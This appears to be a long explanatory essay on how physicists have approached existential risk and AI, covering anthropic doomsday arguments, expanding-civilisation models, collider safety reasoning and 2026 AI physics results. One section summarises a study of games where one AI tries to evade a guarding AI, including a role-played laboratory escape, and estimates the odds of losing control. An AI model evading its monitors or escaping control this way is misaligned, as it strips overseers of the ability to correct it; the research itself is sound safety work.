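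The published replies began in 1994, when *Nature* printed a comment by P. Buch that derived the rule from Bayes' theorem. Gott adopted the derivation, but Caves, whose own comment *Nature* turned down in 2000, showed that it was wrong too. A correct derivation exists, but it requires a starting probability proportional to 1/T² for a total lifetime T, which amounts to knowing of no relevant timescale. In *A Resource Letter on Physical Eschatology*, a guide to the literature on the far future of the universe, Ćirković called Gott's version of the argument "rather fragile".

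Gott's formula omits two of the timescales relevant to humanity. One is the average lifespan of a mammal species, which Gott himself gives as 2 million years. The other is the decades in which people might build AI, which is the period that anyone worried about AI has in mind.

### One doomed world or many

A related argument counts people instead of years. The physicists Brandon Carter and Holger Nielsen and the philosopher John Leslie developed versions of it in the 1980s. Suppose that humanity will either die out soon or spread through space and become R times as numerous in total. If it dies out soon, a randomly chosen human is certain to be among the early ones. If it spreads, the chance is only 1 in R. By Bayes' rule,

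P(long future | early) = P(long) / (P(long) + R × P(short))

If the odds start even and R is a million, the chance of a long future drops to about one in a million.

In *Universal Doomsday* (2013), Gerig, Olum and Vilenkin considered a universe with many civilisations. If a long-lived civilisation has R times as many people as a short-lived one, a random observer is R times as likely to belong to it. This exactly cancels the lower chance of being early in a long-lived civilisation. A milder argument remains, because if long-lived civilisations were common, nearly all observers would live late in one. Our being early therefore suggests that they are rare and that ours won't become one.

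Let f be the fraction of civilisations that are long-lived. The chance that a random observer is early is

P(early | f) = 1 / (1 + f × (R − 1))

Gerig and colleagues start by treating all values of f as equally likely. Bayes' rule then moves the weight towards the low ones, and the chance of a long future falls to roughly 1 divided by the natural logarithm of R. Logarithms grow slowly, so for R of a million this is still 7 per cent. If civilisations have to survive several independent threats, each with its own unknown survival rate, their formula gives lower numbers:

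| Independent threats | Chance of a long future beforehand | Afterwards, if R is a million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 7% |
| 2 | 25% | 1% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 0.2% |

Gerig and colleagues name nuclear war, asteroids and pandemics as threats, but not AI. AI could easily be added, but the results also depend heavily on guesses about threats that nobody has thought of. In one part of the paper, they assume that half of all civilisations survive each threat and that the number of threats is unknown. They try two guesses about that number. Under both, the chance of a long future starts at about 40 per cent (the paper prints 80, but its formulas give 40). When R is a billion, the chance falls to 2 per cent under the first guess and 4 in a million under the second. The guesses differ mainly in how quickly the probability falls as the number of threats becomes very large, and it's hard to see what evidence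 could favour one over the other.

An earlier paper by Joshua Knobe, Olum and Vilenkin, *Philosophical Implications of Inflationary Cosmology*, limits which dangers the argument can make more likely. The argument gives some reason to think that planetary systems like ours usually have a lot of asteroids, but no reason to think that a particular asteroid is heading for Earth, because that asteroid's orbit has nothing to do with other civilisations. The same should hold for AI. The argument might raise the probability that safe AI is hard for anyone to build, but not that one particular company is about to be careless.

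Specialists disagree about whether the argument works. Anyone who accepts the self-indication assumption can ignore it, because that rule favours universes with more observers by exactly the factor by which the doomsday argument disfavours them. Gerig, Olum and Vilenkin disagree among themselves about the rule. *How to Select Observers* (2020) argues that the universal and ordinary doomsday arguments are one effect described in two ways, so that neither can occur without the other. Fergus Simpson's *Apocalypse Now?* (2016) revives the argument in a form meant to hold even under the self-indication assumption, and puts the risk of catastrophe at about 0.2 per cent a year, or 18 per cent a century. The argument also depends on the reference class, the group from which you consider yourself a random draw, and physics doesn't determine which group to use. *The Noonday Argument* (2021) notes that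 it could be as wide as all sentient beings or as narrow as exact copies of your present self.

### Grace's three worlds

The self-indication assumption counters the doomsday argument, but Grace showed that it leads back to a pessimistic conclusion when applied to the Great Filter. In *SIA doomsday* she imagined three planets and three stages of development, with humanity at the middle stage. She considered three possible worlds, all equally likely at first. In each, one planet gets through every stage, and the worlds differ only in where the other two planets stop.

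| Where the filter lies | Planets reaching the first stage | Planets reaching our stage | Planets reaching the last stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first stage | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Between the first stage and ours | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| After our stage | 3 | 3 | 1 |

Weighting each world by its number of observers at our stage changes the odds to 1:1:3 and raises the chance that the filter lies ahead from a third to 60 per cent. With billions of planets instead of three, the filter would almost certainly lie ahead.

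Grace (2010), in *Anthropic reasoning in the great filter*, tried two other rules and found that they also raise the estimated risk of extinction, though one does so reliably only for some choices of reference class. She did not mention AI in the original post. A reader of her summary, *Anthropic principles agree on bigger future*, concluded that people should worry less about AI relative to other dangers, which is the expansion objection again.

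A reply on LessWrong, *SIA won't doom you*, points out that the model leaves out time. Humanity knows roughly how old the Galaxy is, and an empty sky means something different if civilisations have had billions of years to spread than if they are only now appearing. *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument* objects by taking the rule further than Grace did. A civilisation that survived could run enormous numbers of simulated people who believe they are at our stage. If the rule favours worlds with many such people, it might favour worlds where some civilisation got past the filter. *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* reports that doom no longer follows from the rule once the model includes simulations.

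The rule is hard to accept without reservation. In Bostrom's best-known objection, two physical theories fit every experiment so far equally well, but one implies a trillion times more observers. A philosopher who follows the rule can conclude that the theory with more observers is a trillion times more probable, and that physicists needn't run the test that would decide between them. Most people find this absurd, but the rival rules also have odd consequences, including the doomsday argument.

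### What Earth's age can rule out

Tegmark and Bostrom made more modest use of anthropic reasoning in a short paper in *Nature* in 2005. Earth's survival for four billion years does not show that planet-destroying catastrophes are rare, because no one could have observed anything else. Even if a typical part of the universe were sterilised every 10,000 years, any observers would find that their own planet had been lucky so far.

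In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, the longer version, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) got round this problem by using Earth's formation date, 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If catastrophes strike at random with an average gap of τ years, the chance that a region escapes for t years is e^(−t/τ). A small τ would mean nearly all surviving observers live on planets that formed early. Tegmark and Bostrom combined this reasoning with simulations of when habitable planets form, and concluded with 99.9 per cent confidence that τ is more than 1.1 billion years.

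Tegmark and Bostrom apply the bound to accidents of physics, such as a collapse of the vacuum that spreads at the speed of light, to asteroids and exploding stars, and to "annihilation by a hostile space-colonizing robot race". The only AI this covers is AI built by another civilization, because the method works for dangers whose frequency doesn't depend on what a planet's inhabitants do. Nuclear weapons, engineered microbes and human-made AI couldn't harm anyone until people could make them, so the billions of years Earth survived before then are no evidence of how dangerous they are. Tegmark and Bostrom acknowledge that the bound doesn't cover man-made disasters, and remark that there is still plenty to worry about. Their one exception is particle accelerators, since cosmic rays cause similar collisions naturally. They put the risk from accelerators below 10^-12 a year, which they call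 reassuringly small.

They also thank the Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent for spotting loopholes in their first version. Kent described another in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*. He observed that if catastrophes only destroy planets that already exist, a planet's chance of surviving its first few billion years doesn't depend on when it formed, so Earth's late formation isn't evidence of how often catastrophes happen. The inference works only if a catastrophe can also stop a planet from forming later in the same place. An asteroid can't do that, and Kent thought it unlikely that hostile robots would wait for aeons in case a planet formed.

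His criticism is correct for most of the list. The bound does seem to hold for vacuum collapse, the case Tegmark and Bostrom used to get their number, because nothing could form afterwards in a region that had collapsed. Some of the other dangers can be judged on different evidence. For example, no planet from Mercury to Neptune has turned into a black hole. But machines like Saberhagen's Berserkers, which attack only inhabited worlds, would leave the other planets alone, so the survival of those planets is not evidence against them.

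Kent also disputed that an annual risk of 10^-12 is reassuring. With 6 billion people alive, it works out at an average of 0.006 deaths a year, but he argued that the loss would also include every future generation. How much that adds depends on how many people could live in the future.

### How much is there to lose?

Bostrom had estimated this in "Astronomical Waste", published in the philosophy journal *Utilitas* in 2003. He assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains about 10^13 stars. If 10^10 people could live around each star, the supercluster could support 10^23 people at a time. If each person lived about a century, every century of delay in settling the supercluster would mean the loss of 10^23 potential lives, which he gave as about 10^14 a second.

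For his larger figure, he assumed that minds would run on computers instead of in bodies. Advanced technology might use one star's energy to perform 10^42 operations a second, and he assumed a human brain needs about 10^17. Each star could then power 10^25 simulated minds, and the supercluster 10^38. Ćirković's figure of 10^46 lives per century is a hundred million times higher, so the exact number shouldn't be given much weight.

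Bostrom concluded that humanity should put reducing existential risk ahead of expanding quickly. The stars will last for billions of years, so a delay of ten million years loses only about 1 per cent of what humanity could gain from them, whereas extinction loses everything. Cutting existential risk by one percentage point is therefore worth a delay of more than ten million years. Later writers mostly remember this part of the argument. According to *Astronomical waste*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, they tend to use the phrase for the loss from failing to expand, although Bostrom meant the loss from delay.

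The calculation does not involve hostile AI, but its conclusion became one of the main reasons for giving AI risk priority over problems that are certain to hurt people now. That conclusion depends on the view that creating additional happy people is good in proportion to their number. Someone who cares only about people who exist anyway can still think extinction dreadful, but would not multiply its badness by 10^38.

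The calculation also conflicts with the traditional doomsday argument. If the future could contain R times as many people as have lived so far, that argument divides the odds of reaching it by about R. The two factors cancel, so the expected size of the future is no longer astronomical. In the version by Gerig and colleagues, the expected size remains very large. If R is a million, a 7 per cent chance of reaching that future still gives an expected 70,000 future people for each person who has lived so far.

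In 2013, Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg asked how difficult it would be to reach so many stars. Their paper "Eternity in Six Hours" appeared in *Acta Astronautica*, the journal that later published Garrett. In their plan, machines take Mercury apart and make it into solar collectors orbiting the Sun. The early collectors power the mining for later ones, so the work speeds up and takes only decades. The collected energy then launches self-replicating probes toward other galaxies, where they slow down and spread from star to star.

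The universe's accelerating expansion limits how far the probes can get. At half the speed of light, they could travel about 4 billion light-years, measured in today's distances, and reach over 100 million galaxies. At 99 per cent of the speed of light, they could travel about 13 billion light-years and reach 4 billion galaxies. The Sun emits roughly 8 × 10^30 joules in six hours, enough for a perfectly efficient launcher to send nearly four tonnes towards each of those 4 billion galaxies at the higher speed. So the energy in the title isn't absurd. The doubtful parts are whether the machines would still work after billions of years in space and how they would stop at the other end.

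In this plan, AI is automation good enough to build and launch everything, and Armstrong and Sandberg treat it as a tool. They were mainly concerned with the Fermi paradox, which their results make worse, because probes from millions of other galaxies could have reached us by now. An explanation of why we see no sign of aliens has to cover all those galaxies as well as our own.

### Models of expanding civilisations

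If some civilisations do spread like this, the pattern should be simple enough for a cosmologist to calculate. S. Jay Olson, a physicist, did so in *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations* (2014), which *Classical and Quantum Gravity* published the next year. He borrowed a formula that describes bubbles forming and growing in the early universe, much as they do in boiling water. The fraction of space that no civilisation has reached by time t is

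g(t) = exp[−∫ f(t′) V(t′, t) dt′]

Here f(t′) is the rate at which expanding civilisations appear per unit of volume at an earlier time t′, and V(t′, t) is the volume that a civilisation appearing at t′ has filled by time t. The integral is the average number of these volumes that cover a given point. The share of space still untouched is 37 per cent when the average is one and 5 per cent when it is three.

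In a later version, *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations* (2020), Olson reduces a scenario to two numbers, the speed of expansion and a constant that sets how often expanding civilisations appear. He defines these civilisations as ambitious life for which "the control of as many resources as possible" is an instrumental goal. This is Bostrom's language, and *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization* (2016) cites *The Superintelligent Will*. Olson thus assumes that expanding civilisations would have a goal that Bostrom had attributed to superintelligent machines. He thanks Sandberg and Toby Ord for discussions in both the 2016 paper and *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022).

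In *Estimates for the number of visible galaxy-spanning civilizations* (2015), Olson acknowledged that the models are rough. They treat matter as evenly spread through space, use only an approximate rate for the appearance of expanding civilisations, and assume that all of these civilisations behave alike. He added that the models are consistent with no such civilisations existing.

In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021), Robin Hanson and three co-authors then tried to estimate the missing numbers. They divide aliens into loud ones, which expand fast, last long and visibly change the space they occupy, and quiet ones, which don't do all three. They call the loud aliens in their model grabby. Grabby aliens prevent new civilisations from arising in their territory.

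Hanson and colleagues start from the puzzle of why humanity appeared so early. If intelligent life requires n hard steps, its chance of having appeared on a planet by time t grows as t^n. With six steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times longer has a million times the chance. Small stars can burn for trillions of years, so most civilisations should appear long after now. Hanson and colleagues answer that expanding, or "grabby", civilisations set a deadline by eventually taking all the empty space, so anyone who sees an empty universe must live before then.

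The model has three parameters, which they say can each be estimated to within about a factor of four:

- the power n comes from the number of hard steps in Earth's history;
- the overall rate comes from assuming that humanity's date is typical of the dates when grabby civilisations appear;
- the speed comes from the fact that we see none of them, which requires them to follow closely behind their own light.

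"If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare" estimates that grabby civilisations already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe and that each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. It also estimates that humanity would meet a grabby civilisation in 200 million to 2 billion years.

These conclusions are very precise for ones drawn from one planet's history and an empty sky. The puzzle disappears if planets around small stars are seldom suitable for intelligent life. Discussion of the replication study also raised the possibility that such planets support less life even where it arises, which would make humanity's date less unusual. The second parameter assumes that our date is typical, so it has the same reference-class problem as the doomsday argument. The third depends on expansion being visible, which Ivliev disputes. If machines spread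 quietly, the empty sky puts a limit on the number of such civilisations but is much weaker evidence of how fast they travel. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) simplifies the approach further, to individual galaxies where expansion starts at random and spreads outwards in a sphere. This makes the assumptions easier to see but doesn't provide better data.

AI makes no difference to the equations of the grabby model, because a civilisation that keeps control of its machines and a superintelligence that has killed its makers both count as grabby if they spread. Under the model, if our Galaxy has ever had even one other quiet civilisation, fewer than about 1 in 10,000 quiet civilisations go on to become grabby. Discovering an extinct civilisation in our Galaxy would therefore lower our estimate of humanity's chances of getting past the Great Filter, though it wouldn't tell us what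 killed that civilisation.

### Are they waiting for the universe to cool?

In *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) suggested that old civilisations have already expanded and are now aestivating, or sleeping through a hot season. They assumed that civilisations want as much computation as possible, because information processing helps with almost any goal. This is instrumental convergence again, applied to civilisations in general.

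Computers have to erase information, if only to correct errors. Under Landauer's principle, erasing one bit at temperature T takes at least kT ln 2 joules, where k is Boltzmann's constant. The background radiation that fills space is now about 3 degrees above absolute zero. In 1.4 trillion years it will have cooled to about 3 × 10^-30 degrees and will stay there. Each joule would then erase 10^30 times as many bits as it can now. By this estimate, the mass of the Earth alone, saved until then, could power more computation than the mass of the whole observable universe could if it were used today.

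This can explain the silence only if sleeping civilisations are nearly invisible. Sandberg and colleagues point out that stars turn less than 0.1 per cent of their mass into light over their lifetimes, so a patient civilisation could leave them burning. They also acknowledge that the explanation fails if even one civilisation is impatient, and suggest that the sleepers might restrain others.

In *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019) found an error in the hypothesis's thermodynamics. Charles Bennett was an authority on the subject, having shown in the 1970s that computers can in principle run without erasing anything except their errors. Erasing a bit moves its disorder, or entropy, somewhere else. If the background radiation is the only place to put that entropy, erasure takes less energy as the radiation cools, so there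 is a benefit to waiting. But the universe today has many other places to put it.

Suppose a civilisation has a hot object and a cold one. Heat flowing between them can drive an engine that erases bits and puts their entropy into the colder object. This can go on until the two reach the same temperature. The total number of bits it can erase is

(S_max − S) / ln 2

where S is the entropy of the objects now and S_max is the most they could hold with the same energy, both in units that set Boltzmann's constant to 1. The temperature of the sky doesn't appear in the formula. Sandberg and colleagues had in effect treated a civilisation's resources as a battery that can supply energy but can't absorb any disorder, and real stars and planets aren't like that. A civilisation that uses them carefully loses nothing by starting now.

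A civilisation gains by waiting only once it controls all the matter it can reach and has brought it to a single temperature. Even then, it can instead build insulated containers around empty space and use the radiation trapped inside for further cooling. Building them takes matter, so the cooling of the universe gives the civilisation another reason to seize everything within reach. Both sides treat the background radiation as an unlimited sink for heat, and Bennett and colleagues warn that both arguments may fail if it isn't.

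Sandberg confirmed that they had summarised his argument fairly. If they are right, a civilisation that wanted to save its resources would first have to stop matter everywhere from becoming more disordered, which would presumably include putting out the stars.

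## What did physicists add?

Olson assumes in his models that an expanding civilisation will want resources for billions of years. Tegmark (2014), in *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, had already doubted that a machine's goal could last that long. His paper came out four months after the newspaper article he signed with Hawking and, unlike the article, contains an argument that depends on physics.

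### Can a goal outlive the ideas behind it?

Yudkowsky's idea of a "friendly AI" relies on one of Bostrom's instrumental goals, that a machine will try to keep its final goal. If so, a friendly machine should stay friendly however intelligent it becomes. Tegmark thought this sounded plausible, since nobody would accept a brain implant that raised their IQ but made them want to kill their loved ones. But the machine also has a reason to improve its model of the world, and the better model may not include the things its goal refers to.

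Tegmark imagined programmers telling an AI to maximise the number of people whose souls go to heaven. The AI first promotes compassion and church attendance, but then works out how human consciousness operates and discovers that there are no souls. Its goal now refers to nothing, so the AI can't pursue it even if it tries to keep it. Tegmark suspected that the goal "maximize the meaningfulness of human life" might fail in the same way.

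Programmers could try to avoid this by stating the goal in physical terms. A fully precise goal would specify how every particle in the universe should be arranged at the end of time. But time may not have an end, and an arrangement reached earlier wouldn't last. Nor could anyone rank the possible arrangements, most of which contain no stars, planets or people. Some quantities are easier to define, such as the universe's total computing capacity or the share of its matter that makes up a particular organism. Tegmark saw no reason to think maximising any such quantity would keep humanity safe. Humans are a historical accident, he wrote, and not the best solution to any well-defined physics problem, so a superintelligence with a rigorously defined goal could better achieve it by eliminating them.

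Häggström relied heavily on this paper in his discussion of machine goals, but it poses a problem for the theory he was examining. If goals change as understanding grows, nobody can predict what a superintelligence will do by assuming that it will protect its original goal.

A defender of the theory can reasonably reply that a goal can be useful without being definable in particles. Nobody can define checkmate that way, but chess programs pursue it very well. Biologists abandoned the idea of a vital force and can still tell whether a dog is alive. If a machine's new model of the world had no souls in it, the machine might likewise transfer its goal to the nearest thing in that model, perhaps people's moral character. This reduces Tegmark's problem, but the machine's makers still can't check in advance which replacement it would consider nearest.

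Tegmark's other main example supports a different conclusion from the one he draws. Evolution shaped humans to pass on their genes, but humans who understand this still use contraceptives. Tegmark expects that an AI might come to find its programmed goal just as banal. But people had a desire for sex, which used to produce children, and never had the goal of passing on their genes. This is much closer to the agent that learned to walk to the coin's usual place than to the machine that stopped believing in souls. It is also more worrying, because the failure happens in training and doesn't require the system to discover anything.

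The demand for a rigorous definition of "good" applies less to current systems, because developers train language models on examples and feedback and don't have to write a definition down. With this method, though, nobody can inspect a model and see what it has learned in place of a definition.

### Could an experiment destroy the world?

Physicists brought older experience to these arguments, having had to decide several times whether their own experiments might kill everyone. By 1942 Robert Oppenheimer was considering whether a nuclear explosion might set the atmosphere on fire, according to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, recalled that the calculations showed this to be "incredibly impossible".

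IF PAN, a Polish physics institute, dates a written version of the calculation to April 1946, nine months after the first nuclear test. When nitrogen nuclei in hot air fuse, they release energy that heats the surrounding air, while hot electrons radiate energy away. If the losses exceed the gains, the reaction dies out. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react, so the physicists chose the most dangerous value they could justify and made similarly pessimistic assumptions elsewhere. Losses still exceeded gains at every temperature, though the margin shrank as the air got hotter. The physicists concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but also that the argument was complex, its experimental basis was unsatisfactory, and more work was highly desirable.

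Particle accelerators raised new versions of the worry. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven in 2000, reviewers including Frank Wilczek, another signatory of the Hawking article, considered whether it might make a clump of "strange matter" that would convert the whole Earth into the same material. Their main reassurance was that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions on the Moon for billions of years without destroying it.

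*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) explains why the comparison with cosmic rays isn't exact. A cosmic ray hits a stationary target, so anything it makes flies off at high speed and may pass through matter harmlessly, whereas two beams meeting head-on can leave something slow and more likely to react. One influential analysis therefore looked at cosmic rays that collide with each other in open space. Any dangerous clumps from these collisions would slow down in the Galaxy's magnetic fields, end up inside new stars and destroy them. Astronomers know roughly how often stars explode, so the analysis could put the risk at less than 2 in a billion for each year the collider runs.

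In their 2008 review of the Large Hadron Collider, Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano gave three arguments that any black holes it made would not endanger the Earth, each needed only if the ones before it fail. Several different theories imply that tiny black holes would evaporate at once. If they didn't, they would probably keep an electric charge, in which case the ones made by cosmic rays would already have got stuck in the Earth and damaged it. If they were both stable and neutral, they would either take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it, or they would long ago have consumed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

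### What if the reassuring argument is wrong?

Giddings and Mangano gave no probability of disaster, but *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano gave a figure of less than 10^-40 in a talk at a conference on global catastrophic risks. That number is hard to take literally, because the chance that someone has made a mistake somewhere must be far greater.

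Ord and colleagues turned this objection into a formula. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

A safety report gives only P(X | A), the chance of catastrophe if its reasoning is right. Suppose that chance is one in a billion, the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being seriously flawed, and the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed is also one in a thousand. The case where the argument is sound adds about one in a billion to the total risk, and the case where it is flawed adds one in a million. The real risk is then about a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

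An error rate of one in a thousand is not a pessimistic guess. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that 0.1 to 1 per cent of biomedical papers would be retracted if all of them were scrutinised as closely as those in leading journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. The errors can be in the theory, in the model built from it or in the arithmetic. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo bomb understood nuclear physics very well, but their model left out the reactions of one lithium isotope, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the 4 to 8 they expected.

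The strange-matter analysis needed about 30 steps. If each step had just a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance that something was wrong would be about 0.3 per cent, over a million times the risk the analysis calculated. Kent found mistakes in how different versions of the analysis stated its probabilities. Later, when Brookhaven's collider had been running for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety.

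Nobody knows how to estimate P(X | not A), the chance of disaster if the safety argument is flawed. For the Large Hadron Collider, Ord and colleagues set an illustrative limit of 1,000 expected deaths among 6.5 billion people. If the chance of a flaw is one in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15 per cent to stay within that limit, and they thought it overly bold to assume so without further argument. A physicist could reasonably answer that the chance is far lower, because even if the safety review were worthless, the collider would have to be able to make black holes, which is possible only under some speculative theories. But that answer is itself an argument that needs checking. The better remedy is to use several independent arguments that are unlikely to fail together, as Giddings and Mangano did.

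Applied to AI, the correction raises very low estimates of risk, because almost any other number is higher, and lowers very high ones, because almost any other number is lower. Suppose someone has an argument that superintelligence will kill everyone with 90 per cent probability, thinks the argument is 60 per cent likely to be sound, and would otherwise put the risk at 5 per cent. Their overall estimate should be 56 per cent. The correction applies to MIRI's case for expecting extinction as much as to a company's assurance that its model is safe. It matters little for estimates in the middle, and Ord and colleagues remark that a flaw in the argument might change a 10 per cent risk to 10.001 per cent.

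*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that AI doesn't raise the usual puzzle about tiny probabilities, that a big enough imagined disaster could justify forbidding anything, because the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are "very far from tiny". It compares the evidence with what engineers had before the *Challenger* space shuttle exploded. They had no large statistical trials either, and somebody still had to decide whether to launch.

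### The Compton constant

Tegmark wanted AI companies to calculate the probability that a superintelligent AI escapes human control, as the Manhattan Project had calculated the risk that a nuclear test would ignite the atmosphere. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025), which he wrote with three MIT students, calls this probability the Compton constant. It is named after the physicist Arthur Compton, who supposedly supported the first nuclear test because the chance of igniting the atmosphere was below 3 in 100,000.

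They call the story apocryphal, and it is an unreliable precedent. The 1959 magazine article that made it famous, by the novelist Pearl Buck, gave the figure as three in a million, while Bethe remembered the catastrophe as impossible. The 1946 calculation gives a ratio of energy lost to energy gained, not a probability.

Engels and colleagues base their own calculation on games in which one AI tries to evade another that is guarding it. They rate each model's general ability on the scale used for chess players, then estimate how often the guard would win against an opponent rated 400 points higher, a gap that in chess means losing about ten games in eleven. The guard succeeds 51.7 per cent of the time in the easiest game and 9.4 per cent in the hardest, a role-played escape from a laboratory. The Guardian's article on the proposal, *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*,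 reported that Tegmark had found a 90 per cent probability that highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat, which is about the guard's failure rate in the hardest game. Failure in a role-played game is very different from losing control of the world, and Engels and colleagues call their settings simplified. They also note that their models were deceptive only because they had been told to be.

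They add a useful piece of arithmetic. If control is at stake repeatedly, at intervals of τ, and each time there is the same independent chance p of losing it for good, the time by which the odds of still being in control fall to one half is

t = τ × log(1/2) / log(1 − p)

If a society runs one test a year and each test carries a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, its chance of avoiding catastrophe falls to 50 per cent after about six and a half years. With a 1 per cent risk, this takes 69 years. The danger therefore depends on how often a society runs the test as well as on the risk each time.

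Estimating p is harder for a superintelligence. The bomb physicists could calculate the risk because they had a theory of nuclear collisions and electron radiation that had been tested in other experiments. Where they lacked a measurement, they could assume the worst and still get a safe answer, but under worst-case assumptions a superintelligence always escapes. Cosmic rays have also caused collisions like those in a collider countless times in nature. There is no comparable evidence for superintelligence, because nobody has seen one built, unless the absence of alien signals counts.

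AI research has no accepted theory that predicts what goals a given training run will produce, or how skill at a board game or a debate carries over to escaping from a data centre. Researchers have not even agreed on what to measure. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) is still working out what it means to be in control, and treats bad goals as only one of several ways to lose it. *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (2026) proposes studying AI safety through limits on irreversible flows of information, but describes a rigorous theory of this kind as a problem for science to solve.

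Without a theory, experts fall back on judgement, and their judgements vary widely. Engels and colleagues cite Geoffrey Hinton, who thinks loss of control is the default outcome, Yann LeCun, who thinks the chance is negligible, and Dario Amodei, who puts it at 10 to 20 per cent. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found the same range of opinion, from implausible to likely. Tegmark doesn't always rely on calculations. In a July 2026 interview with Democracy Now! he said that humans keep other animals in zoos because the smarter species tends to dominate. That may be right, but it's an analogy from natural history, where the dominated species didn't design and train the dominant one.

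The proposal could still be useful, because a company that published a value for p would also have to publish its assumptions, and outsiders could challenge them one at a time. But readers might remember the number and forget the assumptions, as the 90 per cent headline shows.

### Do the laws of physics limit the danger?

Dan Roberts, a physicist who works on AI at MIT and for the investment firm Sequoia Capital, made the best-known argument on the reassuring side. In his view, frightening stories about AI are based on what is logically possible, without regard for what is physically possible. An AI runs on hardware, which takes up space, uses power and has mass, so in *Black Holes and the Intelligence Explosion* Roberts asks how big that hardware could get.

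Roberts's first constraint is money. When he wrote, training a leading model took a supercomputer costing about $100 million. If each generation costs ten times as much as the last, private companies can afford two or three more, and five would use up the output of the whole world economy. Chips are another constraint, and Roberts cites estimates that silicon transistors can shrink only by a further factor of four before heat causes errors. Bigger machines are also slower in an important respect, because signals between their parts can't travel faster than light.

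The final limit is gravity. The mass of a pile of N identical processors grows in proportion to N, but its radius grows only as the cube root of N. The ratio of mass to radius therefore rises as processors are added, and the pile collapses into a black hole when that ratio passes a fixed value. Roberts estimates that this would happen at roughly 10^37 graphics processors, the chips that run AI models.

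The calculation is right, but the limit is much too high to matter. Roberts takes as his example a server that holds eight processors and weighs 130 kilograms. A pile of these servers at the limit would have the mass of about 150 million Suns and be some 860 million kilometres across, so a signal would need 48 minutes to cross it. Training GPT-4 took about 10,000 processors. An AI that turned the entire Earth into servers, killing everyone, would have about 4 × 10^23, which is still tens of trillions of times too few.

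Roberts more or less concedes this, saying that physical limits probably don't matter to someone who thinks of AI as a very powerful technology, only to someone who imagines an infinitely powerful god. The limits do refute a careless version of the argument, in which a machine keeps improving itself forever. But the argument for catastrophe only needs a machine that can outwit people. About a kilogram and a half of brain tissue is enough for human intelligence, and there is no sign that physics limits machines to just above that level.

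The economic limit is more relevant because it might take effect within a few years. But it depends on costs continuing to rise tenfold, and better methods can get more out of the same hardware. Roberts, who wanted to encourage researchers and founders, ends his essay by calling for such methods.

### Physicists in late 2026

By the autumn of 2026 physicists had more direct evidence about machine ability. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) describes a test that Suvrat Raju, a theorist in Bengaluru, compiled from 50 unpublished research problems. Each was about a day's work for a leading specialist. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra appeared to solve nearly 90 per cent. When Raju's team gave it the solutions to the rest and asked where it had gone wrong, it found subtle errors in the human solutions. The corrected score was 49 out of 50, and Raju slept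 badly for a couple of nights. Each correct answer cost less than $3 on average.

This also gives a rough measure of how often expert arguments are wrong, which Ord and colleagues had to guess. Four or five of the 50 expert answers must have been wrong, which is nearer one in ten than one in a thousand. The contributors hadn't prepared these results for publication, and a safety review would get far more checking. But Andreas Karch of the University of Texas, who wrote one of the faulty answers, now sends Astra one of his old papers every day, and Kagan-Kans reports that it has comments on nearly all of them.

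In October OpenAI announced a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists. The physics blog 4gravitons, in *Yang-Mills Exists* (2026), traces the theory to 1954. Part of modern particle physics is based on it, but nobody had shown that it makes mathematical sense in four dimensions. KITP's *Statement by the Yang-Mills Working Group* names David Gross, a Nobel laureate, as chair of the group interpreting the result. The group held the proof back while it checked, which annoyed mathematicians who wanted it released at once. 4gravitons had some sympathy with the delay, because even if the mathematics works, somebody who knows physics has to judge whether it describes Yang–Mills theory. A computer can confirm that a conclusion follows from a set of definitions, but not that the definitions match what people meant, and the designers of a friendly AI would face the same difficulty.

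The group accepted the proof. According to 果壳's *数学已被AI攻陷，物理学还能撑多久？* (2026), a Chinese account of the same interviews, most physicists thought it technically impressive but had assumed the result all along. AI had not yet made a major discovery about nature. Daniel Harlow of MIT said physics might hold out longer than mathematics because no machine can certify that a theory of quantum gravity is the true one. Other physicists put their field only six to twelve months behind mathematics. Matthew Schwartz of Harvard, who had hundreds of agents working for him at once, expected AI to write whole papers by the summer of 2027 and to be beyond human understanding a year later.

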